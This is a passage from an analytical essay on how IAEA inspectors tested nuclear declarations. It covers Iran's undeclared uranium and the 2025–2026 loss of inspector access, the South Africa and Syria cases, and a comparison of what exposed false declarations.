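Iran could move the 10 kg from one set of accounts to the other, but it could not eliminate it by changing the waste figure. In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that measurement error could not explain the real gap at the laboratory, and in August and September it said the gap was larger than the agency had first thought. On 2 October Iran answered that the agency's results were "not correct" and that the Isfahan accounts "must be revised". The agency refused, because revising them would only have reopened the gap at Isfahan.

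Iran's main defence is that the material had been under the agency's seal since 2003. This is a good argument that nobody removed uranium after that, but it does not rule out earlier removal. It also makes it more likely that the waste never contained as much uranium as Iran had declared.

An innocent explanation is still possible. Iraq had overstated both the uranium dioxide it received from Brazil and the amount it used, and Iranian chemists might also have kept poor records. The agency says it cannot tell whether the missing uranium was used up, was mixed with declared material or is still outside safeguards. It concluded that the laboratory had produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal, which supplied the metal for the neutron sources. That much natural uranium contains only about 70 grams of uranium-235, roughly a thousandth of a significant quantity. The metal matters because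 it connects a declared laboratory, through Iran's own figures, with the work the agency thinks took place at Lavisan-Shian.

### The May 2025 report

In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of these issues. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, issued it on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. In the introduction, he bases the assessment on "all safeguards-relevant information" available to the agency.

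The agency concluded that the locations were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s and used some undeclared nuclear material, as quoted in Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Iran had then kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The agency also reported "no credible indications" that Iran was running such a programme in 2025.

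Accounts differ on which three of the four locations belonged to the programme. UN News (2025) names Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. Albright and colleagues name Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, and say Iran later stored what was left at Turquzabad. The Board left Marivan off its list of places where Iran had failed to declare material and activities, probably because the agency believes only that Iran planned to use nuclear material there.

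Albright and his co-authors argue that the IAEA was too cautious. They think the term "structured" is misleading because weapons work continued after 2003 on a smaller scale and better hidden, and they criticise the agency for not covering the rest of the archive. The IAEA's 2015 assessment had also found some work after 2003.

### Iran's reply

Iran published an 18-page rebuttal on 3 June. Iran says somebody planted the particles. It told the agency in June 2023 that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find their origin, and in May 2025 it showed a visiting official what it called traces of sabotage.

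This is not absurd. Israeli agents had stolen the archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and they might also have been able to scatter dust at Turquzabad. Israel had publicly named the site almost five months before inspectors took samples there. Iran said that it had no recordings from the time because the cameras there were installed only after the site appeared in the media.

But a saboteur could not have changed the satellite images, which showed Iran demolishing Varamin in 2004 and moving containers at Turquzabad from 2010, or the laboratory's accounts, which Iran itself kept and later corrected. A saboteur would also have had to plant several kinds of uranium at Turquzabad and conversion particles at Varamin. If the match with the laboratory is right, the saboteur would also have needed uranium with the laboratory's signature. Iran could have strengthened its case by giving the agency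 the evidence its security services said they had found, but in the rebuttal it was still promising further documents.

Iran also says that the agency relied on forged documents from an enemy state. Documents from a hostile source need to be checked, but the hostility doesn't show that they are false. When the IAEA checked the Niger letters, it found within hours that they were forged. The information about Varamin and Turquzabad, by contrast, led inspectors to places where they found uranium that Iran had not declared. Forged documents would not explain that uranium, so Iran has to assume sabotage as well. Iran's objection is stronger for Marivan and Lavisan-Shian, where inspectors had less physical evidence to compare with the documents.

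Iran also complains in its rebuttal that the agency made new accusations without first discussing them. This may be true of the UF6 cylinders, but Iran wrongly lists the uranium disc at Lavisan-Shian among the new claims. The agency had given Iran its assessment of that site in January 2022 and described the disc in its February 2025 report.

Finally, Iran argues that the Board closed all these questions in December 2015. The Board did close its consideration of them, and Iran could reasonably have expected no more questions about the subjects covered in that year's final assessment. But the Board never found Iran's declarations complete, and it asked for reports of any new grounds for concern. Inspectors took the swipe samples at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan after 2015. A Board vote also cannot release Iran from its duty to declare all its nuclear material.

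Iran also pointed to the IAEA's conclusion that Iran's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 2024, but the dispute was about material Iran had not declared.

### The confidential documents

The agency also reported that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained some of the agency's highly confidential documents. According to Albright and colleagues, these included questions that inspectors planned to ask at upcoming inspections. The agency wrote that Iran's obtaining the documents "raises serious concerns regarding Iran's spirit of cooperation". It did not explain how Iran got them.

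This could make false statements harder to catch. Inspectors caught Iraq and Iran in false statements partly because officials did not know how much the inspectors knew. An official who has read the questions in advance can prepare an answer that fits the agency's evidence, and workers can clean the rooms that inspectors are about to ask for. In the rebuttal, Iran denounced one paragraph of the report as "slander" made without proof. It was probably referring to this accusation, though it did not repeat it.

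### New plants and modified Code 3.1

In 2003 Iran accepted modified Code 3.1, which requires it to give the agency the first design information for a nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. This stricter rule replaced the 180-day rule, which had arguably let Iran build Natanz in secret. Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in February 2021 and has since announced new reactors without giving the agency their designs.

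Iran says the rule was a voluntary measure under the 2015 nuclear deal (the JCPOA), which it was entitled to suspend after the United States left the deal in 2018. The IAEA has the stronger argument. Iran had accepted the rule 12 years before the deal existed, and the IAEA points to an article of the safeguards agreement under which neither side can change such arrangements alone. The deal does give Iran's claim some support, because it lists the rule among Iran's commitments, which would seem unnecessary if the rule already applied.

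Under the old rule, a state can keep a plant secret until it is nearly ready. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June.

### The resolution and the attacks

On 12 June, the Board had found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Nineteen of its 35 members voted in favour, with China, Russia and Burkina Faso against and 11 abstaining, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The resolution, published in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), based the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several locations. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

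As in 1993 with North Korea, the Board did not have to decide what the undeclared material was for. Iran replied that it would open a new enrichment site and install better centrifuges at Fordow, DW reported.

Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The bombing began a day after the vote, but the IAEA's account gives only the order of events, which is not evidence that the vote caused the bombing. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and the agency had withdrawn all of them by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

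### The uranium that inspectors lost sight of

Until the attacks, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was the best-verified part of its declarations. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) gives the agency's estimate of Iran's UF6 on 13 June 2025. The last two columns of this table are calculated from that estimate. They are upper limits because each batch was enriched "up to" the level given.

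| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 184.1 | 37 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 440.9 | 265 | 10.6 |

The 60 per cent uranium was only a twentieth of the total weight, but it was the most important part because most of the enrichment needed to reach weapon grade, 90 per cent, had already been done. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 60 per cent there are two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, and at 90 per cent there is one for every nine. Iran argues that no rule forbids enriching to 60 per cent under safeguards, and the IAEA agrees, but no other state without nuclear weapons has done it.

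Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The agency estimated the other 8 kg from what Iran had told it and from the plants' operating records. So it had a good figure for one day in June 2025, but it has not been able to check any of the material since.

Restoring continuity of knowledge will be harder than recounting the material. If inspectors find every cylinder intact, they can weigh and sample the contents and compare the total with the old figure. If some cylinders are missing, inspectors will have to work out whether the bombs destroyed them, rubble buried them or somebody took them away. UF6 that escapes from a broken cylinder reacts with moisture in the air and leaves a powder, which inspectors could detect in the debris but could hardly weigh. Inspectors had a similar problem with the explosives that Iraq said it had used up in quarries. They may therefore find it hard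 to tell whether an Iranian account of losses in the bombing is true.

Some of the material may be in tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. In February 2026 the agency reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, and asked to go in. Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was there. Satellite images cannot show what is inside the tunnels or the vehicles.

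### From Cairo to the Security Council

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Later that month, the Security Council's six earlier resolutions on Iran came back into force, including the demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on the stockpile, and Iran said the same day that the Cairo agreement was over.

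Iran let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, but in February 2026 it told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" at the bombed ones while threats continued. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspectors stopped work once more. They returned at the start of June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

On 10 June the IAEA Board noted in a further resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that Iran had done nothing in a year to remedy its non-compliance. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against and can veto any Security Council action.

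Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports an Iranian spokesman's claim that the so-called non-compliance was a result of the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which the Board made the day before the first attack and based on events since 2019. They explain the loss of access to the bombed sites much better. Iran's ambassador told the Board that safe access to them was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's president said later that month that the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

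In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States replied that the IAEA saw no technical or safety reason to stay away. Iran was also keeping inspectors out of facilities that the June 2025 attacks had not touched, which bomb damage cannot explain. The IAEA lists 13 such facilities, three of them at Bushehr. Iran might still fear that inspectors' reports on its surviving uranium would help someone bomb it, but the safeguards agreement has no provision for suspending inspections for that reason.

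By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into any bombed site or said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Grossi told the Board on 19 November that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the past quarter. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it had not seen Iran's stock for at least 17 months.

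## South Africa and Syria: how doubts about a declaration were settled

Iran's case was still open in late 2026, but the IAEA has closed two others in which a declaration looked doubtful. South Africa's declaration turned out to be essentially right. Syria had failed to declare a nuclear reactor and its fuel.

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and sent the IAEA its initial report on 30 October. At the time, it held more than 800 kg of highly enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of about 70 per cent, according to *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015). SIPRI (2020), a research institute in Stockholm, calls the declared stockpile the first official indication of a weapons programme. Perricos, who worked on the case for the IAEA, said in the PNNL conversations that the agency would eventually have had to point this out itself, because nobody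 would make that much highly enriched uranium just to fuel South Africa's research reactor.

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. It had completed six and made the uranium core for a seventh. Keeping the weapons program secret had not broken South Africa's safeguards agreement, because a state has to declare its nuclear material but not the material's past uses. But the bombs made any gap in the accounts more worrying. The seven cores had contained about 385 kg of uranium, or about 55 kg each, so 55 kg missing from the declaration could have meant a hidden bomb.

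### The gap in the uranium-235

The uranium for the bombs came from the Pilot Enrichment Plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, which made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989. An enrichment plant only separates isotopes, so the amount of uranium-235 that goes in must equal the amount that comes out in the enriched and depleted uranium, plus any losses. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported that inspectors had calculated this balance and found an "apparent discrepancy", as if some uranium-235 were missing. They found another at a larger plant that made low-enriched fuel for power reactors.

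The IAEA did not give either discrepancy in kilograms. The invented figures below, for a plant with roughly the same output as the real one, show how easily a large gap could arise. The hypothetical plant takes in 321 tonnes of natural uranium and produces 1 tonne of highly enriched uranium and 320 tonnes of depleted uranium.

| Uranium-235 (kg) | If the depleted uranium is 0.50% uranium-235 | If it is 0.46% |
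|---|---|---|
| In the natural uranium | 2,280 | 2,280 |
| In the highly enriched uranium | 680 | 680 |
| In the depleted uranium | 1,600 | 1,472 |
| **Unaccounted for** | 0 | 128 |

An error of 0.04 percentage points in the analysis of the depleted uranium creates a gap of 128 kg, or about five significant quantities. South Africa's managers had measured the valuable product carefully but had no formal programme for checking measurements of the depleted uranium, which was worth little. Waldo Stumpf, who had chaired the committee in charge of dismantling the bombs, said in a conference talk that more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium contained far more uranium-235 than all the highly enriched uranium (Stumpf, 1995). Nobody had mixed the contents of the cylinders or analysed them accurately enough for safeguards.

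The enrichment of the real depleted uranium was uncertain by 15.6 per cent. Based on the balance alone, this made the amount of uranium-235 in the highly enriched product uncertain by 256 kg at two standard deviations, enough for about five of South Africa's bombs. The balance therefore could not show whether South Africa had hidden enough uranium for a bomb.

### Fifteen years of operating records

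Inspectors needed another way to work out how much the plant had made. South Africa first offered them its operating records. The inspectors said these were not enough, and also obtained the accounting records, the history of uranium imports and transfers, and figures for electricity consumption since 1980. A safeguards agreement requires a state to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

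For a plant running steadily, the basic calculation is:

P = F × (x_F − x_D) / (x_P − x_D)

P is the weight of the product and F the weight of uranium fed in. The x terms are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the depleted uranium. If a plant takes in 100 kg of natural uranium a day, leaves 0.5 per cent uranium-235 in the depleted uranium and enriches the product to 90 per cent, it makes about 0.24 kg of product each day it runs.

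The pilot plant's daily records contained the data for such a calculation. They listed how many separation units were working, how fast uranium was flowing in, and the results of analyses of the feed, product and depleted uranium, as von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos describe in *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*. Technical reports explained why the plant had performed worse than its design suggested. The plant mixed the uranium gas with hydrogen, and in August 1979 the two reacted so violently that the plant stopped for eight months. It did not produce highly enriched uranium again until July 1981.

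A member of the team recalled in the PNNL conversations that inspectors had to recreate 15 years of operations with hand calculators. South Africa let them take only a few sample pages of the records out of the country. To test whether the records were genuine, the FBI and agencies from other countries dated these pages independently, and all got the right dates. The team member had never doubted the records because the people who kept them had recognisable habits that would have been hard to fake.

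These methods couldn't rule out false entries that operators had made at the time. But false production figures would also have had to fit the electricity consumption, the flow of uranium and the transfers to other buildings. The operators would have had to start falsifying records years before South Africa decided to let inspectors in.

Most of the gap at the pilot plant disappeared when inspectors examined these records further, especially those for highly enriched uranium recovered after the plant closed. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (September 1993) said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium-235 balance was consistent, and that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

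The gap at the second plant had a clearer explanation. Inspectors modelled the plant's operation day by day and found that, during one period, much more uranium-235 had gone into the depleted uranium store than the accounts showed. The accountants had used inaccurate nominal values instead of measurements. Samples from the store confirmed that the operating records were more accurate than the accounts. Correcting the accounts essentially closed the gap, showing that the missing uranium had been in the declared cylinders.

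### What inspectors saw in South Africa

By September 1993 inspectors had made 22 trips to South Africa and carried out more than 150 inspections. Officials let them into every place they asked to see, including abandoned buildings and a military test range. Stumpf describes a standing invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason". The main limit on their work was that South Africa would not name the countries that had sold it uranium outside safeguards, so inspectors could not check the shipping documents.

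Access alone did not expose the weapons programme. Acting on information from member states, inspectors visited Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert in 1992. They entered a corrugated metal building about 20 metres wide, which their hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. They took environmental samples and reported no evidence of nuclear tests there. South Africa had never tested a bomb at Vastrap, but it had dug two deep shafts for tests, and Stumpf says that in 1987 it put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them. The inspectors had probably entered that shed.

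South African officials had cooperated on access but claimed not to know in detail what such places had been for. After de Klerk's speech, inspectors could interview the people who had run the programme. They visited the vaults and workshops where those people had built and stored the bombs, and in July 1993 they watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and concrete.

South Africa had destroyed most of its classified weapons documents by 23 March, the day before the speech, while the IAEA was still investigating its declaration. It had also dismantled the bombs without inspectors present. Iraq's missing destruction records left a doubt that inspectors could never remove, but South Africa still had more important evidence: the uranium itself, melted into ingots that inspectors could weigh and analyse, and records of how much had gone to the weapons factory and come back. Inspectors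 compared the two organisations' figures and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had been under safeguards since the agreement took effect.

Perricos and a colleague who could read Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault comparing logbooks for each bomb with the surviving parts and their serial numbers. South Africa also had no dismantling records for its first device and had not recorded transfers of natural or depleted uranium to the weapons programme. These gaps mattered less because the material could not have made the core of a bomb.

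The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* attributes the agreement on highly enriched uranium partly to counting stocks that South Africa had not reported before. This conflicts with the IAEA's 1993 report, which found that South Africa had returned the weapons uranium in time and that the plant's output matched the initial declaration. Inspectors did later find small amounts of uranium in thousands of waste drums. Albright says measuring these took years and added slightly to the declared stock.

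The IAEA therefore accepted South Africa's account without an exact balance. South Africa adopted the Additional Protocol in 2002, but the agency's statement for 2010 was the first to include the conclusion that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

### Syria's bombed building

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour (also spelled Deir Ezzor) in eastern Syria. American officials said in April 2008 that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help to make plutonium. Syria, which had already cleared away the ruins and put up another building on the site, said it was a military building with no nuclear purpose.

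Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria had not declared any such uranium there, and said the particles came from the missiles Israel used.

Like Iran's later claim of sabotage, this explanation let the government accept the laboratory results and dispute only how the particles got there. Some armour-piercing weapons do contain uranium, but it is normally depleted uranium, and these particles were natural uranium. The IAEA also considered the particles' shape and chemistry, and judged that they were unlikely to have come from missiles.

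The samples still did not prove that the building was a reactor. A reactor produces plutonium and fission products only when it runs, so one that had never started could leave only dust from its fuel. A uranium workshop could have left similar particles. Better evidence came from satellite images of the building and from its large supply of cooling water, which inspectors thought would suit a reactor.

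Syria refused further visits to Dair Alzour and did not let inspectors into three other places that the IAEA suspected were connected with it. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building at Dair Alzour had very probably been a reactor. Its Board found Syria in non-compliance in June and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. In 2024, the last year of Bashar al-Assad's rule, inspectors took samples at the three other places. They found particles of processed natural uranium at one of them, but Syria still had not declared where the uranium came from.

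### What the new government opened

Assad lost power in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to work with the IAEA. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that in August 2026 inspectors visited Dair Alzour and a second location that Syrian officials had identified to them. At Dair Alzour they saw cooling infrastructure consistent with a reactor.

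On 1 September the agency reported that the bombed building had been a reactor under construction (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). It had also confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected location. Fuel rods made in Syria contained 55 tonnes of it. The rest was scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*.

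The rods weighed 55 tonnes, more than the roughly 48 tonnes of fuel in North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. If a reactor had irradiated all of them as lightly as the North Korean fuel sampled in 1992, they would have contained about 16 kg of plutonium, or two significant quantities. Grossi said the Syrian reactor was configured to produce material for possible use in weapons, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). Israel bombed it before it could make any plutonium.

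Syria's new government had a reason to expose its predecessor and show that it could be trusted, so inspectors would have needed to be careful if it had supplied only documents or accusations. But it could hardly have faked tonnes of uranium metal and fuel rods, and inspectors could compare these with a building that intelligence agencies had described in 2008.

Syria gave the IAEA the missing accounting reports and the designs of the reactor, the fuel plant and the store. The uranium is staying in Syria, with seals or cameras to show whether anyone moves it. Topçular (2026) reported in *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı* that the Board then closed the case.

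### Records, witnesses and places

Inspectors relied most on old records in South Africa and on access in Syria because they had different questions to answer. In South Africa they already had the uranium and needed to know whether there had once been more. They could not have learned from site visits what the pilot plant had produced on a particular day in 1983. In Syria they did not know where the uranium was, and once officials took them to it, they could count and weigh it.

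In both countries, officials gave inspectors the most useful information after their government stopped protecting the secret. De Klerk ended the secrecy while still in office, three years after ordering the bombs dismantled. Syria ended it only after Assad fell, 18 years after inspectors had found the first particles. Throughout that time, the inspectors' samples justified asking for access, but the agency could not use them to find the fuel or force anyone to share what they knew.

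The IAEA can check the 73 tonnes more easily than it can check that Assad's officials never had more. South Africa still had the engineers and logbooks from its plant when inspectors arrived. In Syria, reconstructing how much uranium entered the fuel plant depends on the files and witnesses that survived the bombing, the civil war and the change of government.

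## What the nuclear cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the seven cases below, inspectors or governments had evidence that seemed to contradict a declaration. Five of the declarations were false, but South Africa's in 1991 and the nuclear part of Iraq's in 2002 were essentially true. An apparent contradiction was therefore not enough to show that a declaration was false.

| Case | What the state declared | First contradicting evidence | Who supplied it | Delay between activity and exposure | The state's explanation | How the matter ended |
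|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Safeguarded uranium, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and one uranium plant | Calutron parts, first in reconnaissance photographs and then on trucks | Governments, then inspectors | 5 years for the crash plan, 13 for the laser work | A series of partial admissions | Non-compliance in 1991; a coherent picture by 1997 |
| South Africa, 1991 | Over 800 kg of highly enriched uranium | A gap in the uranium-235 balance | Inspectors | None, as there was no hidden bomb material | Poor measurements of depleted uranium | Accepted as consistent in 1993 |
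| North Korea, 1992 | About 90 grams of plutonium from one campaign | Plutonium dates and isotope ratios | Inspectors | Up to 3 years | Old waste and uneven irradiation | Non-compliance in 1993; amount never established |
| Iraq, 2002 | No nuclear programme since 1991 | Aluminium tubes and forged letters | Governments | None, as there was no programme | Tubes for rockets; no uranium purchase | Invasion in 2003; declaration later confirmed |
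| Iran, 2003 | Centrifuges developed without nuclear material | Reports of secret plants, then uranium particles | An exile group, then inspectors | 4 years for the centrifuge tests, 12 for the uranium import | Leaking valves and contaminated imports | Non-compliance in 2005; Board's inquiry closed in 2015 |
| Syria, 2008 | No reactor and no fuel for one | Intelligence on a bombed building, then uranium particles | The United States, then inspectors | Reactor nearly finished in 2007; fuel found 19 years later | A military building hit by uranium-bearing missiles | Non-compliance in 2011; case closed in 2026 |
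| Iran, from 2018 | No nuclear material at four locations | A stolen archive, then uranium particles | Israel, then inspectors | About 15 years for the weapons work, up to 9 for the Turquzabad store | Forgery, sabotage and ordinary industry | Non-compliance in 2025; still open |

Five conditions helped to expose the false declarations:

- Physics or bookkeeping tied the declared quantities together.
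- Some trace lay outside the state's control.
- The state did not know how sensitive the measurements were.
- Outside information told inspectors where to look.
- Inspectors had the authority to go there.

A state could be caught without meeting all five conditions. North Korea's account failed before the IAEA had any information about the camouflaged waste sites. States that were never caught may also have met some of them, so looking at what happened when a condition was missing is more useful.

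### What happened when a condition was missing

North Korea gave the IAEA a weight, a date and a source for its plutonium, and each limited what the others could be. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the more a state has to declare, the more detailed any lie must be, which makes it easier to disprove. It gives the example of Syria, whose atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of the mineral barite. Syria said the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration.

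Weapon design has no such links, because design calculations use up no uranium and so leave inspectors no material balance to check. Iraq was therefore able to deny for more than four years that it had tried to build a bomb, while its denial of uranium enrichment lasted less than three months. Even where links exist, they can be too imprecise to help. South Africa's uranium balance was uncertain by about five bombs' worth, so inspectors had to use the plant's daily records instead.

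Iran demolished most of Varamin, but inspectors still found processed uranium there. Levelling Lavisan-Shian removed the evidence more effectively. The IAEA has no incriminating sample from that site, so it bases its conclusions on documents and on a gap in another laboratory's uranium accounts. Missing physical evidence can also hurt a state that is telling the truth. Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons without witnesses, so it could not prove that they were gone.

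Inspectors depended less on surprise than the North Korean case suggests. North Korea let them take swipes around its glove boxes, apparently without realising what a laboratory could learn from the samples. By the time inspectors took swipes at Kalaye Electric, Iran knew about the particles at Natanz and had renovated the workshop, but the inspectors still found enriched uranium there. States were also exposed because they did not know what inspectors had learned from other people. Iraq handed over the chicken-farm documents because it did not know what Hussein Kamel would reveal.

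Before the Gulf War, nobody had told the IAEA where to look in Iraq. The Washington Institute, an American research organisation, reports that the IAEA later found nuclear activities at thirty sites there, only one of which Iraq had declared as containing nuclear material. Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that in the four most prominent cases of illicit activity, the agency appeared to be meeting its formal timeliness goals during the violations. This is possible because those goals concern the diversion of material inspectors already know about.

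Baker concludes that tips from intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for finding undeclared sites. Inspectors can detect a state's lies about a declared site without such tips, as they did in North Korea. But a tip is useful only if the IAEA can test it, as it did with the Niger letters and the information about Turquzabad.

Iraq could not lawfully refuse inspectors after the Gulf War, but North Korea and Syria kept them out of the places that mattered most. Olli Heinonen's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (UNIDIR, 2020) reviews eight cases in which the Director General reported a breach of a safeguards agreement to the agency's Board. The agency carried out a special inspection in only one of them, Romania, whose government had requested it. North Korea refused one, and the agency did not ask for one in the other six. Heinonen, a former head of the agency's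 safeguards department, suggests that the threshold for using this power may have become too high because the agency uses it so rarely.

A refusal can still lead to a finding of non-compliance, as North Korea's did, but that finding does not reveal what the state was hiding.

### Exposing a lie, learning the truth and changing what a state does

Saying that inspectors "caught" a state can mean that they showed its declaration to be false, found out what was true, or got the state to change its behaviour. Few cases include all three.

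Inspectors showed that declarations by Iraq, North Korea and Iran were false. They can do this quickly, because they need only one conflict between the declaration and the evidence that no honest account can explain. Evidence against North Korea's declaration began to emerge about two months after North Korea submitted it. The finding on Syria was less certain. In 2011 the IAEA concluded only that the bombed building had very probably been a reactor.

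Finding out what was true took much longer, because inspectors had to learn the amounts, places and people involved. They had most of the truth about Iraq by 1997, after a war, a seizure of documents and a defection. They learned enough about South Africa once its government opened its records and admitted to the bombs. In Syria they had to wait for a change of government. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the new authorities told the IAEA about the hidden uranium in a letter of 17 July 2026.

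The Board closed the Syrian case unanimously on 9 September, the same day it voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear* reported that the resolution encouraged Syria to keep excavating the reactor site. Britain told the Board it still wanted to know where the uranium had come from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

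Iran's early case shows that inspectors can sometimes learn part of the truth while a government is still keeping secrets. Inspectors determined that most of the highly enriched particles had come from abroad, and Iran eventually gave dates for its plutonium work that fitted the samples. But they have not learned where the containers from Turquzabad went. In North Korea, they never learned how much plutonium the government had separated before 1992.

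Exposure has rarely been enough to change what a state does. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the NPT. It then froze its main plutonium facilities for eight years in return for promised reactors, but tested a bomb in 2006. Iran suspended enrichment during talks with European governments but later resumed it. In 2015 it accepted new limits in return for sanctions relief.

Iran has since reduced its cooperation. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that, at a Security Council meeting that October, Grossi appealed to Iran for immediate access. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA answered in November that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect.

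*Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* (Kerr, 2019) lists Iraq, Libya and South Africa among the states that gave up nuclear weapons or programmes to develop them. In Iraq, inspectors helped by destroying equipment and monitoring the factories, but Iraq had also lost a war and was under an embargo. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it had to declare anything. Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its programme, and only then told the IAEA about more than a decade of work on enrichment. Israel bombed Syria's reactor before it could run, and the IAEA learned about the reactor afterwards.

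By 2002 Iraq had ended its nuclear programme, and inspectors had made good progress toward establishing this, but the governments that mattered most did not believe them. Inspectors may therefore find the truth and still fail to change what other states do.

### Baker's review of the record

Baker's 2023 review covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. It concludes that the strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure. For the NPT, that system is a comprehensive safeguards agreement combined with the Additional Protocol.

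Safeguards agreements without the Protocol did much worse, except in North Korea. Baker finds that they repeatedly failed to reveal secret facilities, including those in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The IAEA also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and foreign purchases for a weapons programme in South Korea.

This weakness was partly deliberate. Baker reports several explanations from experts, who give little evidence for them. By these accounts, the negotiators relied on intelligence agencies and thought most states would find it too difficult to build a complete set of nuclear plants. They also considered far-reaching searches politically unacceptable and knew of no good way to find hidden sites. Governments changed their minds after the 1991 discoveries in Iraq, and the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as environmental sampling.

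Some of Baker's favourable findings depend on how one classifies a case. Baker writes that no state has attempted to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but Iraq's crash plan for its safeguarded reactor fuel came very close to such an attempt. Baker also writes that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT. North Korea made its bombs after announcing its withdrawal, but it used a reactor it had operated as a member.

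Baker counts the IAEA's discovery of undeclared activities in Iran as a success for the Additional Protocol, but notes that governments had supplied tips about at least some of the sites. The IAEA's 2025 report makes this success look less impressive. Iran kept undeclared material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until at least two years after it began provisionally applying the Protocol in January 2016. Inspectors took samples only after Netanyahu had named the site. Still, the Protocol gave them the right to go there, and the particles they found provided independent evidence for Israel's accusation.

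### The lies nobody found

All of these cases became public, so they cannot show how often inspectors catch a false declaration. Calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how many false declarations inspectors missed.

Standard safeguards detected two of Heinonen's eight cases, the breaches in North Korea and Egypt. Information from outside the IAEA pointed to the breaches in Iraq, Iran and Syria, while Romania, South Korea and Libya reported their own. The share of all breaches that standard safeguards detected depends on how many are still secret, which is unknown. If another eight are, the share falls from a quarter to an eighth.

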